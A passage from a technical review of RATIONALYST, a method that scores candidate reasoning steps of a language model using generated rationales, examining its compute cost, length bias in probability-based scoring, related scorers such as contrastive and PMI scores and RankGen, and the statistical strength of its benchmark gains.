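Jiang and colleagues describe the method's computational overhead as minimal. They compare it with normal beam search and count only generating the rationales, which are usually short, as extra computation. The method also takes more memory than the generator alone. The generator and the probability model can share one set of weights, but the rationale generator needs its own. At two bytes per parameter, each 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes.

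The time that rationales add depends on how the program schedules the work. Suppose a rationale has 15 tokens and each of the three candidates has 25. A graphics processor can generate the candidates in parallel, in about the time it takes to generate one. If it generates the rationale first, the round needs 40 sequential stages of token generation instead of 25, an increase of 60 per cent. With implicit supervision, the generator doesn't need the rationale, so the two models can run at the same time, and the shorter rationale will be finished before the candidates. Only the scoring then adds time, and it is fast because a model can process all of a candidate's tokens at once, so the added time could well be small. It would be larger with explicit supervision, because the generator can't start until the rationale is finished.

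Comparing against beam search makes the overhead look smaller, because beam search already generates several candidates per step. Compared with an ordinary single solution, generating three candidates also adds tokens. In the example above, each round generates 90 tokens, while an ordinary solution would generate 25.

The amount of computation is larger still, because models also process the tokens they read. If each model caches its computation on the prefix, and the generator and probability model share a cache, the generator processes 75 tokens of candidates in each round. The rationale generator processes 40, because it reads the last chosen step before writing its rationale. The probability model reads the rationale and all three candidates, which adds 90. The total is 205 tokens per round, about eight times as many as for a single solution. With these numbers, a fair baseline would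 be a majority vote over about four solutions if only written tokens count, or about eight if read tokens count too.

### Details the paper leaves open

The generator seems to sample three candidate steps, since the description of the baseline mentions choosing from "these 3 samples". Algorithm 1 defines $N$ as the "number of sampled rationales", although its loop runs over candidate steps and generates only one rationale per round. The text says that setting top-k to 3 lets the generator sample three steps, but in most software top-k restricts each token to the k most likely choices. It's less clear whether the generator was also restricted in this way. If it was, the candidates would often be nearly identical, and the scorer would have little to choose between.

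It is also unclear whether the program divides a candidate's log-probability by its length. As written, the algorithm uses the probability of the whole step, which tends to favour short steps. Training averages the loss over tokens, and the filter gives less weight to distant tokens, but neither establishes how the search treats length. If one candidate has a log-probability of −6 over 10 tokens and another has −8 over 20, the first ranks higher by total, but the second ranks higher by average, at −0.4 per token against −0.6.

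The paper also doesn't specify how the rationale appears in the probability model's input. During filtering, it came just before the text to be predicted. The same placement would be natural here, but an instruction-tuned model could give quite different probabilities if the rationale were in the user's message instead of in the solution. It is also unclear whether the temperature of 0.7 applies to the rationale generator as well as the generator. If it does, a second run from the same prefix could produce a different rationale and rank the same candidates differently.

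The paper is unclear about whether the generator receives rationales as input. An appendix says that the generator's input includes the last rationale "generated by the agent model", but in Algorithm 1 the agent writes steps and a different model writes rationales. The printed MATH example places each rationale between the generator's input and its output, as explicit supervision would. However, the prompts for GSM8K and ECQA contain only the question and the steps so far. The paper's introduction also uses "rationale" for the visible steps of a chain of thought, so "rationale" in the appendix most likely refers to the last step the generator wrote.

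## Why a probable step is not always a good step

A step's probability depends on its wording and length as well as its content. The last step of the clips problem could be "She sold 48 + 24 = 72 clips altogether", or a longer sentence that first explains that we are adding the April and May figures. Suppose the two versions have 12 and 30 tokens. In each, the first token has a log-probability of −5 and every other token has −0.3. The table also includes a wrong version of each, with 82 in place of 72, which lowers the total log-probability by 4.

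| Step | Tokens | Sum | Average per token | Average without first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | 12 | −8.3 | −0.69 | −0.30 |
| Short, wrong | 12 | −12.3 | −1.03 | −0.66 |
| Long, correct | 30 | −13.7 | −0.46 | −0.30 |
| Long, wrong | 30 | −17.7 | −0.59 | −0.44 |

Length affects the ranking more than correctness does here, whichever rule is used. The sum ranks both short steps above both long ones, so the short wrong step ranks above the long correct one. The average favours the long steps instead, and ranks the long wrong step above the short correct one.

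RATIONALYST's algorithm, as written, uses the sum. The 18 extra tokens lower the long step's score by 5.4, which is more than the 4.0 the rationale added to the correct step in the earlier example. A difference in wordiness could therefore outweigh the rationale's contribution.

### Why averaging favours long steps

For a step of $n$ tokens, let $a$ be the log-probability of the first token and $b$ the average of the others. The average over the whole step is then

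$$\frac{1}{n}\,a + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) b$$

The first token of a step is usually much less probable than the rest, because the reasoning could go in many directions at that point. In a longer step, that token counts for less.

Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, ran into this problem while choosing training data. Four models each wrote five solutions to 800 mathematics problems, and a fifth model's average log-probabilities determined which five of the 20 solutions to each problem to keep. The solutions it kept had consistently longer steps. They print the step "But again, only some cases are covered", whose eight tokens start with −6.69 and −4.38 and average −2.15. A 67-token step that also begins "But again" averages −0.41. The sums are about −17 and −27, so the sum favours the short step and the average favours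 the long one. (The two steps come from different places, so a search wouldn't have to choose between them.)

One of their remedies leaves out the first token of every step. Another uses linear regression to estimate the effect of the share of tokens that begin a step, then subtracts it. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on the solutions each method selected and tested it on 500 competition problems. Accuracy was 59.4 per cent with the plain average, 77.8 per cent with first tokens left out and 80.0 per cent with the regression. Some of that gain may have another cause, since the plain average also tended to pick solutions from a single source model.

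Leaving out the first token gives the two correct steps in the table the same average, because all their other tokens are equally probable. In the printed pair, it only reduces the gap between the averages from 1.74 to 1.17, because the second token of the short step is improbable too. It could also harm a search, because the first token often determines which direction a step takes, which is a large part of what the scorer has to judge.

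### A large model as the scorer

Cutting every candidate to the same length avoids the choice between sum and average. *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (Chegini and Feizi, 2026) builds a greedy search this way. A small model samples K chunks of, say, 20 tokens each, a much larger model computes their probabilities, and the program keeps the most probable chunk and repeats. The large model generates no text, and neither model needs training as a scorer.

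They tried two scores. Let $\ell(c \mid h)$ be the average log-probability per token of a chunk $c$ after the prefix $h$. The plain score is $\ell_{\text{large}}(c \mid h)$, computed by the large model, and the contrastive score is

$$\ell_{\text{large}}(c \mid h) - \ell_{\text{small}}(c \mid h)$$

Suppose one chunk averages −0.40 under the large model and −0.30 under the small one, while another averages −0.50 and −0.90. The first chunk has the higher plain score. The second has the higher contrastive score, +0.40 compared with −0.10 for the first, because the large model assigns it a much higher probability than the small model does.

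When chunks have equal lengths, the sum and the average give the same ranking, so length gives no chunk an advantage, except when one is shorter because it finishes the solution early. Chunks can also break off mid-sentence, so one candidate may contain the improbable start of a new step while another just continues the current one. A plain score would still tend to rank the second higher. The contrastive score should cancel some of this bias, since the start of a step is usually improbable for both models.

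Chegini and Feizi justify fixed-length steps by splitting ordinary solutions into steps and plotting the large model's average probability against step length. Longer steps scored higher on all three datasets. But the plot pools steps from different problems, and they didn't run a search that scored whole steps by likelihood, so they haven't shown how much the bias would reduce accuracy.

The table gives accuracy in per cent with K = 32 and 20-token chunks. The first three rows use a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen generator with a 32-billion-parameter scorer, and the other rows use a 1-billion-parameter Llama generator with a 70-billion-parameter scorer. Minerva Math has 272 questions. In the column for finished answers, the large model scores 32 complete solutions by average log-probability.

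| Models and test | Majority vote | Finished answers | PRM search | Plain chunks | Contrastive chunks | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 79.7 | 80.7 | 92.3 | 90.4 | 92.5 | 94.8 |
| Qwen, MATH | 63.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 | 67.4 | 68.8 | 78.0 |
| Qwen, Minerva Math | 26.1 | 21.3 | 32.4 | 36.0 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 56.0 | 60.2 | 77.3 | 81.2 | 83.9 | 95.1 |
| Llama, MATH | 36.0 | 32.2 | 46.8 | 44.2 | 46.4 | 68.0 |
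| Llama, Minerva Math | 7.4 | 11.4 | 12.5 | 15.4 | 21.7 | 46.0 |

The contrastive search beat the vote everywhere, by as much as 28 points on GSM8K with the Llama models. It also beat or nearly matched a search guided by a 72-billion-parameter PRM, the larger version of Zhang and colleagues' released scorer. The comparison with the PRM search looks reasonably fair, because with 20-token chunks the two searches made similar numbers of decisions on GSM8K and Minerva Math. On MATH, the numbers of decisions were closer with 50-token chunks, and at that length the contrastive search with Qwen scored 69.6, against 69.8 for the PRM search.

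With the Llama models and K = 8, the contrastive search solved 71.3 per cent of GSM8K problems. Eight independent solutions included a correct one for only 70.5 per cent of the problems, so no method of choosing among them could have done as well.

Scoring finished answers by likelihood was much less successful. On MATH with the Qwen models, accuracy fell from 55.8 per cent with 8 solutions to 52.6 with 32, although coverage rose from 71.0 to 83.8. The extra solutions apparently included wrong ones to which the large model gave a higher likelihood than the right ones. Chegini and Feizi attribute the failure to timing, because scoring only finished solutions can't stop an early error. The length bias may also have contributed, since finished solutions vary in length. But accuracy had already begun to fall with 100-token chunks, which are nearly all the same length, so timing seems to matter.

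The scorers in these two pairs are about 20 and 70 times larger than the generators. The large model alone, with greedy decoding, beat every guided search in the table. Guiding the small model may not save computation either. On GSM8K with K = 8, a contrastive Qwen solution averages 173 tokens before the final answer, so the large model reads about 1,400 tokens of candidates to reach 85.7 per cent accuracy. Alone, it writes about 164 tokens and reaches 94.8 per cent. The large model reads tokens faster than it writes them, so the search might still save time, but it uses roughly eight times as much of the large model's arithmetic.

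The advantage also shrinks when the two models are closer in ability. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, a 72-billion-parameter scorer and K = 16, the contrastive search averaged 63.7 per cent over five benchmarks, compared with 60.1 for the vote and 65.2 for the PRM search. On GSM8K it did no better than the vote (91.7 against 91.9). All the tests were in mathematics, and the two models in each pair came from the same family.

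On GSM8K with the Qwen models, the PRM search also produced solutions 80 per cent longer than those from the contrastive search. *CoLD* (2025) found that trained PRMs can have a length bias of their own.

If the large and small models were the same model, every contrastive score would be zero. RATIONALYST likewise uses one network as both its probability model and its generator, so its score can add information to the generator's own probabilities only through the rationale.

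### Subtracting what was likely anyway

A generic step such as "Let's think about what the question is asking" can be probable whatever the question is. Pointwise mutual information, which Lee and colleagues used for training labels, corrects for this by subtracting the log-probability of the same text without the question. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) proposed a similar correction for short answers, because probability is split between different words for the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC".

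Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *MITS*, used it to guide a beam search over reasoning steps. For a question $q$ and steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log p(s_i \mid q, s_{1:i-1}) - \log p(s_i \mid s_{1:i-1})\big]$$

Each new step adds one bracket, so the program doesn't need to recompute the earlier ones. If a generic step has a log-probability of −10 with the question and −11 without it, it adds only 1. A more specific step with −20 and −35 adds 15, although it is less probable as text. A bracket is usually positive, so the total grows with the number of steps. Li and colleagues therefore divide the total by $n$. This raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 65.9 to 68.5 per cent on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions.

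A step can be specific to the question and still be false, as an example from Li and colleagues shows. The question is whether the substance with CAS number 8009-03-8 (a chemical registry number) is harmful for a rash. The first step identifies the substance as toluene diisocyanate, an industrial chemical, but the number belongs to petroleum jelly. The step's log-probability is −55.5 with the question and −85.5 without it, so the question raises it by 30. The step scores well largely because it repeats a number from the question that would be very hard to guess otherwise. The solution still reaches the right answer, "false", and Li and colleagues present it as correct.

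The same effect gives high scores to steps that restate the question. In another of their examples, about storing ammonia safely, the step that goes through the four answer options adds 120, while the other three steps add 21, 9 and 49. In the clips problem, "Natalia sold 48 clips in April" would probably score well too, since nobody could predict the 48 without reading the question.

With the same Qwen model, the full method beat a majority vote over 32 solutions on all three benchmarks. Part of the gain came from weighting each solution's score by how many others shared its answer. The table lists results with this weighting separately from results for choosing the solution with the highest score alone.

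| Benchmark | Majority vote (%) | Highest score alone (%) | Full method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 56.1 | 63.3 | 68.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 81.2 | 84.3 | 90.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.7 | 74.8 | 78.8 |

On StrategyQA, the search took 64 seconds per problem and the vote took under 3, so a vote given equal time could have used many more solutions. Li and colleagues also didn't run the search with plain log-probability as the score, so the effect of the subtraction itself is unknown.

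### Measuring what the rationale adds

RATIONALYST could use a similar subtraction, removing the probability that a step has without the rationale. For a candidate $x$, prefix $T$ and rationale $r$, the score would be

$$\log p_M(x \mid T, r) - \log p_M(x \mid T)$$

This measures what the rationale adds. Apart from the filter's weights, it is the predictive gain that Jiang and colleagues used to choose their training rationales. It would also reduce the length bias, because a token that is equally probable with and without the rationale contributes nothing. It would take little extra computation, since the generator has already computed the second term while writing the step.

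In the earlier example with three candidates, the differences were −3.5 for the restatement, +4.0 for the correct sum and +3.5 for the incorrect one. The correct sum has the highest difference, but its lead over the incorrect sum falls from 4.5 to 0.5 because most of the original lead didn't come from the rationale. Subtracting the background probability removes some useful knowledge of arithmetic along with the bias towards generic steps.

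A compromise would be to keep some of the original score. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) does this while a model writes its final answer. It takes the log-probability computed with the rationale and adds $\alpha$ times the difference. With $\alpha = 1$, the correct sum in the example would score −5.0 + 4.0 = −1.0, the incorrect sum −6.0 and the restatement −14.5.

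Nobody seems to have published a test of either score for ranking candidate steps. The answer-writing experiment is the closest, but its "rationale" is the model's own chain of thought, and the adjustment changes each token's probability as the model writes. *RLP* (2025) trains a model to write thoughts that help predict the next token, using a similar difference as the reward.

### Plausible and correct

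All these scores rely on the assumption that better reasoning is more probable text. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested this assumption with 14 models and six benchmarks. Across different questions, more probable answers were usually more likely to be correct. But among 32 answers to the same question, the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero. It was positive about as often as negative, except on competition mathematics, where the average was positive.

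The comparison within one question is closer to a step scorer's task, which is to choose between continuations of the same prefix. The comparison across questions partly reflects difficulty, because a model can be both confident and correct on easy questions. Difficulty may also explain why *PiCSAR* (2025) found that correct solutions were mostly short and highly probable.

Correlations within a question tended to be higher when the model got more of its answers right. Weighting a majority vote by probability mostly made it worse. In these tests the model scored its own complete answers, with no rationale, so the results don't directly measure how well RATIONALYST ranks steps. But they suggest that the generator's own probability is a poor starting point outside mathematics. Chegini and Feizi had the advantages of using a scorer much stronger than its generator and testing only in mathematics.

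Common mistakes are probable text, and no correction to the formula removes that problem. Suppose the price of a 100-dollar coat goes up by 20 per cent and then down by 20 per cent. The coat now costs 96 dollars, but plenty of people have written something like "the two changes cancel, so the coat costs 100 dollars again". If the scorer has learned the same mistake, the sum and the average can both be higher for the false step. Subtracting the probability without the question doesn't help much, because the step is specific to this question. Subtracting the probability without the rationale could make things worse if the rationale mentions that equal changes cancel. The contrastive score helps only if the large model is less prone to the mistake than the small one.

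Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, where random choice would give 33 per cent. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and, even after allowing for that, between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5.

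## What rationale-guided search achieved in tests

Jiang and colleagues tested RATIONALYST in 2024 on seven benchmarks, with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct generating the candidate steps at a temperature of 0.7. On all seven, accuracy was 2.1 to 5.7 percentage points higher than with the same generator and no scorer. It is much less clear how much of that gain came from the rationales.

### Results on seven benchmarks

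Besides GSM8K, MATH and ECQA, the tests used four benchmarks. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. In ProofWriter, it judges whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules, and Jiang and colleagues used only the problems with proofs more than five steps deep. ARC-Challenge consists of difficult school science questions, and MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. The prompts contained two to eight worked examples, depending on the benchmark.

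The table gives accuracy in per cent. The middle version of RATIONALYST was trained only on the 14,000 rationales from GSM8K and ECQA, and the full version was also trained on the 65,000 from the Pile.

| Benchmark | Questions | No scorer | Without web rationales | Full RATIONALYST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 77.6 | 80.3 | 81.6 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 28.0 | 31.4 | 32.5 |
| ECQA | 17,944 | 72.6 | 74.5 | 75.2 |
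| HellaSwag | 10,000 | 58.2 | 59.1 | 60.3 |
| ProofWriter | 600 | 86.4 | 88.2 | 90.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 77.6 | 78.8 | 80.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,000 | 39.6 | 41.2 | 45.3 |

The gain was largest on MMLU-Pro, at 5.7 points. Relative to the generator's error rate, the gain was largest on ProofWriter, where the error rate fell by almost a third, from 13.6 to 9.3 per cent. On HellaSwag, the error rate fell by only a twentieth.

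Two of the ECQA figures are doubtful. Jiang and colleagues say they used the ECQA validation set, which is unlikely to have 17,944 questions when the training set has about 7,600. They also give the full system's accuracy as 75.2 in two tables and 76.2 in another. The average gain of 3.9 points in their abstract fits only the higher figure, since 75.2 gives an average of 3.8.

Jiang and colleagues point out that the gains can't come from copying a stronger model, since every part of the system started from the same 8-billion-parameter model. They describe RATIONALYST as a supervisor for any reasoning model, but they tested it only with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. Because the rationale generator started from the same model, it may suit that model's style of reasoning better than another's.

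### What the web text added

Leaving out the web rationales lowered accuracy on every benchmark, by 0.7 points on ECQA and up to 4.1 on MMLU-Pro. The average loss was 1.8 points, about half of the full system's average gain.

The web text mattered most on tasks unlike the two that supplied the other rationales. On GSM8K, ECQA and MATH, the version without web text achieved about 70 per cent of the full gain. On the other four benchmarks it achieved between 28 and 43 per cent. This fits Jiang and colleagues' suggestion that web pages contain more varied reasoning and more specialised knowledge than word problems and commonsense questions. But the researchers had selected the web documents to resemble the benchmarks, so these results show only what web text chosen with the tests in mind can add.

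The full version also had more than five times as many training rationales. The paper includes no comparison with 79,000 rationales from labelled datasets, or with 14,000 from a mixture that includes the web, so some of the improvement could come from having more training data, regardless of source.

Several of these differences are also small enough to be luck. If a model answers a proportion $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

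$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 80 per cent on GSM8K's 1,319 questions, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points. The difference between two independent runs has a larger standard error, whose square is the sum of the squares of the two runs' standard errors. For the two versions of RATIONALYST on GSM8K, it is about 1.5 points. As a rough rule, a difference should be at least twice its standard error before anyone relies on it.

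The next table applies this to the six benchmarks with a plausible number of questions. All figures are percentage points.

| Benchmark | Gain over no scorer | Standard error | Effect of web rationales | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| MATH | 4.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 2.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| ProofWriter | 4.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
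| MMLU-Pro | 5.7 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 0.6 |

The full system's gains are at least two standard errors on every benchmark except ARC-Challenge, where the gain is just under two. The separate effect of the web rationales is clear only on MMLU-Pro, where it is more than six standard errors. On GSM8K it is less than one, so that result alone is weak evidence that web text helps with word problems.

These calculations slightly overstate the uncertainty because both versions answered the same questions. The standard error of a paired difference depends on how often only one version gets a question right, which the paper doesn't report. If that happened on 10 per cent of GSM8K questions, the standard error would be about 0.9 points, and at 20 per cent it would be about 1.2. The 1.3-point difference would be less than two standard errors in either case.

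All seven results favour web text, which is some evidence that it helps. If it made no difference and the results were independent, all seven would favour it only once in 128 times. But the results aren't independent, because the same two trained rationale generators produced all of them. One generator may have come out of training slightly better by chance, and a standard error based on the number of questions doesn't account for variation between training runs. Measuring that variation would require training each version several times, but Jiang and colleagues report a single figure for each version on each benchmark.

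### Comparison with other scorers

Jiang and colleagues also compared RATIONALYST with three other scorers on GSM8K and ECQA. Two were LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-4, which they prompted to rate the partial solution after each candidate step. The third was LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on each benchmark's training set to judge finished solutions, much like the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues.

| Scorer | GSM8K (%) | ECQA (%) |
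|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 72.6 |
| Prompted LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 77.4 | 71.5 |
| Fine-tuned verifier of finished solutions | 79.2 | 74.3 |
| Prompted GPT-4 | 80.0 | 74.7 |
| RATIONALYST without web rationales | 80.3 | 74.5 |
| Full RATIONALYST | 81.6 | 76.2 |

The RATIONALYST paper describes its model as consistently better than GPT-4 at this job. An 8-billion-parameter rationale generator competing with GPT-4 is interesting, but the lead is small. On GSM8K the full system is ahead by 1.6 points, about one standard error. On ECQA it is ahead by 1.5 points or 0.5, depending on which of the two figures is right. Without the web rationales, RATIONALYST is ahead by about four questions on GSM8K and slightly behind on ECQA.

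The prompts also made it hard for the other models to rank steps. The models had to score each partial solution with a whole number from 0 to 3, where higher meant more likely to be correct. With only four possible scores, ties must have been common. A true restatement of the question and a useful calculation could both earn a 3, and the search would then have no reason to prefer the calculation. Jiang and colleagues don't explain how they broke ties. RATIONALYST's probabilities almost never tie, and its rationale can raise the score of the step that makes progress.

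This may account for part of the poor result with prompted LLaMA-3. Jiang and colleagues, after reading some of the solutions, instead think the model has trouble telling its own outputs apart, as other researchers had found. Asking GPT-4 or LLaMA-3 to choose the best of the three steps directly would have been a stronger comparison, because the model would have had to choose between correct candidates.

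The verifier of finished solutions is hard to assess because the paper doesn't state how many solutions it chose from. Cobbe and colleagues used 100 per problem. A verifier that chooses among three is far less likely to find a correct one, so its result would reflect the small number of solutions as well as its own quality.

None of the comparisons includes a PRM trained on step labels from people or from trial completions, although both kinds existed by then. Jiang and colleagues list this among the paper's limitations. It is probably the most important gap for someone choosing a scorer for mathematics, since learning from web text is attractive mainly because it might replace those labels.

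### The missing controls

The paper describes the baseline only as using no verifier. Without a verifier, a system can't benefit from extra candidates even if it samples them. RATIONALYST could beat the baseline for several reasons that have little to do with web text or even with rationales.

The prompted LLaMA-3 scorer's result rules out one of them. This scorer also selected among candidates from the same generator, yet it scored 77.4 on GSM8K, slightly below the baseline, so extra candidates are evidently not enough without a good way of choosing. But it wrote out a rating and didn't use the candidates' probabilities, so its result doesn't show what happens when a search simply prefers probable steps.

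Measuring how much of the gain comes from the rationale would require ranking the same candidates by probability without one. Neither the main text nor the appendices report such a test, so the rationale's share is unknown. Some of the gain may come from avoiding the less probable steps sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

Two other runs would have been useful. The first would use LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct without fine-tuning to write the rationales from a prompt, to measure what the 79,000 training examples contributed. The second would give each search a rationale written for a different problem. If accuracy still rose, the content of the rationale could hardly be the cause.

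Jiang and colleagues give two arguments that training on rationales is better than training on the original documents. First, language models have mostly seen collections like the Pile already, so seeing the documents again should add little. Second, a rationale contains the reasoning itself, while a document contains much else. Both arguments are sensible, but the paper has no experiment that tests them.

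### How strong was the baseline?

Meta publishes its own scores for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct without search or a scorer. The July 2024 figures below come from Meta's model description *Llama 3.1 8B*, which includes the older model for comparison.

| Benchmark | Baseline of Jiang and colleagues (%) | RATIONALYST (%) | Unaided model, by Meta's measurement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.6 | 81.6 | 80.6 |
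| MATH | 28.0 | 32.5 | 29.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.6 | 80.7 | 82.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.3 | 45.5 |
| Average | 55.7 | 60.0 | 59.4 |

On these four benchmarks, RATIONALYST's average gain is 4.3 points over the paper's baseline and 0.6 over Meta's figures for the unaided model. By Meta's figures, the unaided model does slightly better than RATIONALYST on ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro, and RATIONALYST is ahead by more than about a point only on MATH.

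The comparison is rough because Meta used different prompts and its own evaluation software, and such details can easily change a score by a point. When Meta first released the model in April 2024, it reported 79.6 on GSM8K and 30.0 on MATH, each about one point away from its other measurement. The gap is much larger on MMLU-Pro, where Meta's score for the unaided model is 5.9 points above the baseline of Jiang and colleagues, even though both used five worked examples and had the model reason before answering.

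A likely reason is that the search setup itself lowers accuracy. The generator writes only one sentence per request and samples it at a temperature of 0.7. Both could cause errors in solutions that it would have completed correctly in a single response. RATIONALYST may then be recovering much of the accuracy that the setup lost. That would still be a real effect of the scorer, and it would not explain the 4.1 points gained from web rationales on MMLU-Pro. But it would be of little use to someone who could get the same accuracy by letting the model write its whole answer at once.

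### Majority voting

RATIONALYST's gain on GSM8K should be compared with the gain from a majority vote that uses the same amount of computation, about four to eight ordinary solutions by the earlier estimate, but the paper does not include this comparison. In an appendix, Jiang and colleagues report that adding RATIONALYST to a majority vote over 64 solutions improved accuracy on both GSM8K and MATH. They give no figures, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

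The researchers left out the multiple-choice benchmarks because they thought voting might inflate the scores there. With only a few options, wrong answers can't vary as much as they do when the answer is a number, but it isn't obvious why this would inflate the scores.

If combining the scorer with voting improved results, that would suggest the scorer corrects some mistakes that voting doesn't, as GRACE seemed to do. However, if all 64 solutions used RATIONALYST with three candidates per step, the generator wrote about as much text as it would for 192 ordinary solutions. A vote using the same amount of compute would need at least that many, although each one after the first 64 probably adds very little.

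### Speed

Jiang and colleagues found that RATIONALYST added less than 5 per cent to the running time when they ran both models with vLLM, a program that serves language models efficiently. Memory use roughly doubled, but they note that the proportional increase would be much smaller with a 70-billion-parameter generator, since the rationale generator would still have 8 billion parameters.

They don't specify the baseline for the 5 per cent. It was probably a search that also samples several candidates, because 5 per cent seems too low for a comparison with a single ordinary solution.

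### Can people read the rationales?

Jiang and colleagues also claim that the rationales are accurate and easy to understand. To check this, they read some that RATIONALYST wrote for test problems from MATH, a benchmark that supplied none of the model's training rationales, and found them useful for following the generator's reasoning. They also judged these rationales easier to understand than the thoughts written for the same problems by Quiet-STaR, an earlier method that trains a language model to write short thoughts as it processes text.

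The paper describes this check only as "manual observation" and gives no number of samples or scoring rules. The researchers judged their own system, apparently knowing which method produced each rationale. The printed examples are readable, and most people would understand "Substitute the expression for $y$ into the first equation," but this doesn't show that the rationales help people catch mistakes. A study could test that by asking people to find errors in solutions with and without the rationales.

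Jiang and colleagues marked some of the model's output by hand and found that its accuracy closely matched the 95 per cent they had aimed for when filtering the training data. They don't give the exact figure or define an accurate rationale. If accuracy is 95 per cent and errors are independent, a five-step solution has a 23 per cent chance of including at least one flawed rationale ($1 - 0.95^5$). This helps explain why the search did better when the generator didn't see the rationales.

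### Later work and newer models

Jiang and colleagues presented RATIONALYST at the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Vienna. Searches for the system by name found no independent replication, later version or practical use up to late 2026, though they could have missed papers that use the method without featuring its name. The code, data and trained model are public, and an 8-billion-parameter model takes little compute to run, so a small research group could run the missing controls.

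*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) finds that training models on rationales sometimes makes them perform worse, depending on how difficult the task is. The finding doesn't apply directly to RATIONALYST, which doesn't retrain the generator, but it gives some reason for caution about untested tasks. RATIONALYST improved results on all seven tasks tested, but with only one small model, which isn't enough to assume that a new task would benefit too.

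Newer models score higher than RATIONALYST on these benchmarks. Three months after the original Llama 3, Meta released Llama 3.1, whose smallest version has the same 8 billion parameters. Meta measured this version, without any search, at 84.5 per cent on GSM8K, 51.9 on MATH, 83.4 on ARC-Challenge and 48.3 on MMLU-Pro. All four scores are higher than RATIONALYST's, and the MATH score is 19 points higher. The largest version, with 405 billion parameters, scored 96.8, 73.8, 96.9 and 73.3 on the same four tests.

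Small models have continued to improve since then. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* reports that Qwen3-8B, also with about 8 billion parameters, scored 89.2 per cent on GSM8K with one ordinary chain of thought, 7.6 points more than LLaMA-3 with RATIONALYST. A vote over three solutions raised Qwen3-8B's score only to 89.6 per cent.

A model that already scores 96.8 on GSM8K can't gain four points, because it gets only about 42 questions wrong. Testing whether rationales help current models would require harder problems. It might also require a different kind of step, since recent reasoning models work at length and correct themselves along the way, and prompting them for one sentence at a time would probably hold them back.

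## Other training signals drawn from running text

RATIONALYST learns rationales from running text, but the same text can train models in other ways. A document records which passage came next, so a scorer can learn to tell real continuations from false ones. Researchers can also measure whether a thought inserted partway through the text makes the following words easier to predict. RATIONALYST's filter uses this measurement to choose training data. Other researchers use it to reward the model that writes the thought, which improves the generator but doesn't produce a scorer.

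### Matching a prefix with its continuation

In *RankGen*, Krishna, Chang and colleagues (2022) trained a scorer on unlabelled books and web text. RankGen is a 1.2-billion-parameter encoder, a network that reads a passage and outputs a vector. It computes vectors $\mathbf{p}$ for the prefix and $\mathbf{c}$ for a candidate continuation, and the score is their dot product.

The training method is contrastive learning, which raises the scores of true matches relative to false ones. For each prefix $p_i$, the researchers took the real continuation $c_i$ and had a language model write another, $g_i$. They grouped 1,536 of these triples from one document into a batch $B$, so that the real continuations of other prefixes could serve as false continuations for this one. The loss is

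$$-\sum_{i \in B} \log \frac{\exp(\mathbf{p}_i \cdot \mathbf{c}_i)}{\sum_{j \in B} \exp(\mathbf{p}_i \cdot \mathbf{c}_j) + \sum_{j \in B} \exp(\mathbf{p}_i \cdot \mathbf{g}_j)}$$

Suppose there are only three candidates. The real continuation scores 5, a passage from elsewhere in the book scores 3 and the model-written text scores 4. The fraction is then 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the real continuation's score and the other two scores.

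The best search with RankGen kept two prefixes, sampled ten 20-token continuations of each, and ranked them by score. Krishna and colleagues hired English teachers and writers to compare its output with text from ordinary nucleus sampling, which draws only from the more probable tokens. Three people judged each of 200 pairs without knowing which method had produced which text. The majority preferred the text chosen with RankGen in 74.5 per cent of pairs overall, 81 per cent when a small GPT-2 model wrote the text and 68 per cent when a much larger T5 model did.

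RankGen had the advantage of more computation, since its search took 5.9 seconds and a single ordinary sample took 0.8. But the extra samples alone probably don't explain the preference. On MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely machine text resembles human text, ordinary sampling averaged 77.3. Choosing the most probable of 20 samples lowered the score to 65.2, while choosing with RankGen raised it to 83.4. Choosing the sample that shared the most words with the prefix gave 79.7, so counting shared words achieved almost 40 per cent of RankGen's gain.

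### Coherence without validity

When the evaluators preferred RankGen's text, 81 per cent of the reasons they gave concerned its fit with the prefix, mostly in topic and continuity. Another 8 per cent concerned its better common sense. Krishna and colleagues note that the output still sometimes contained factual errors.

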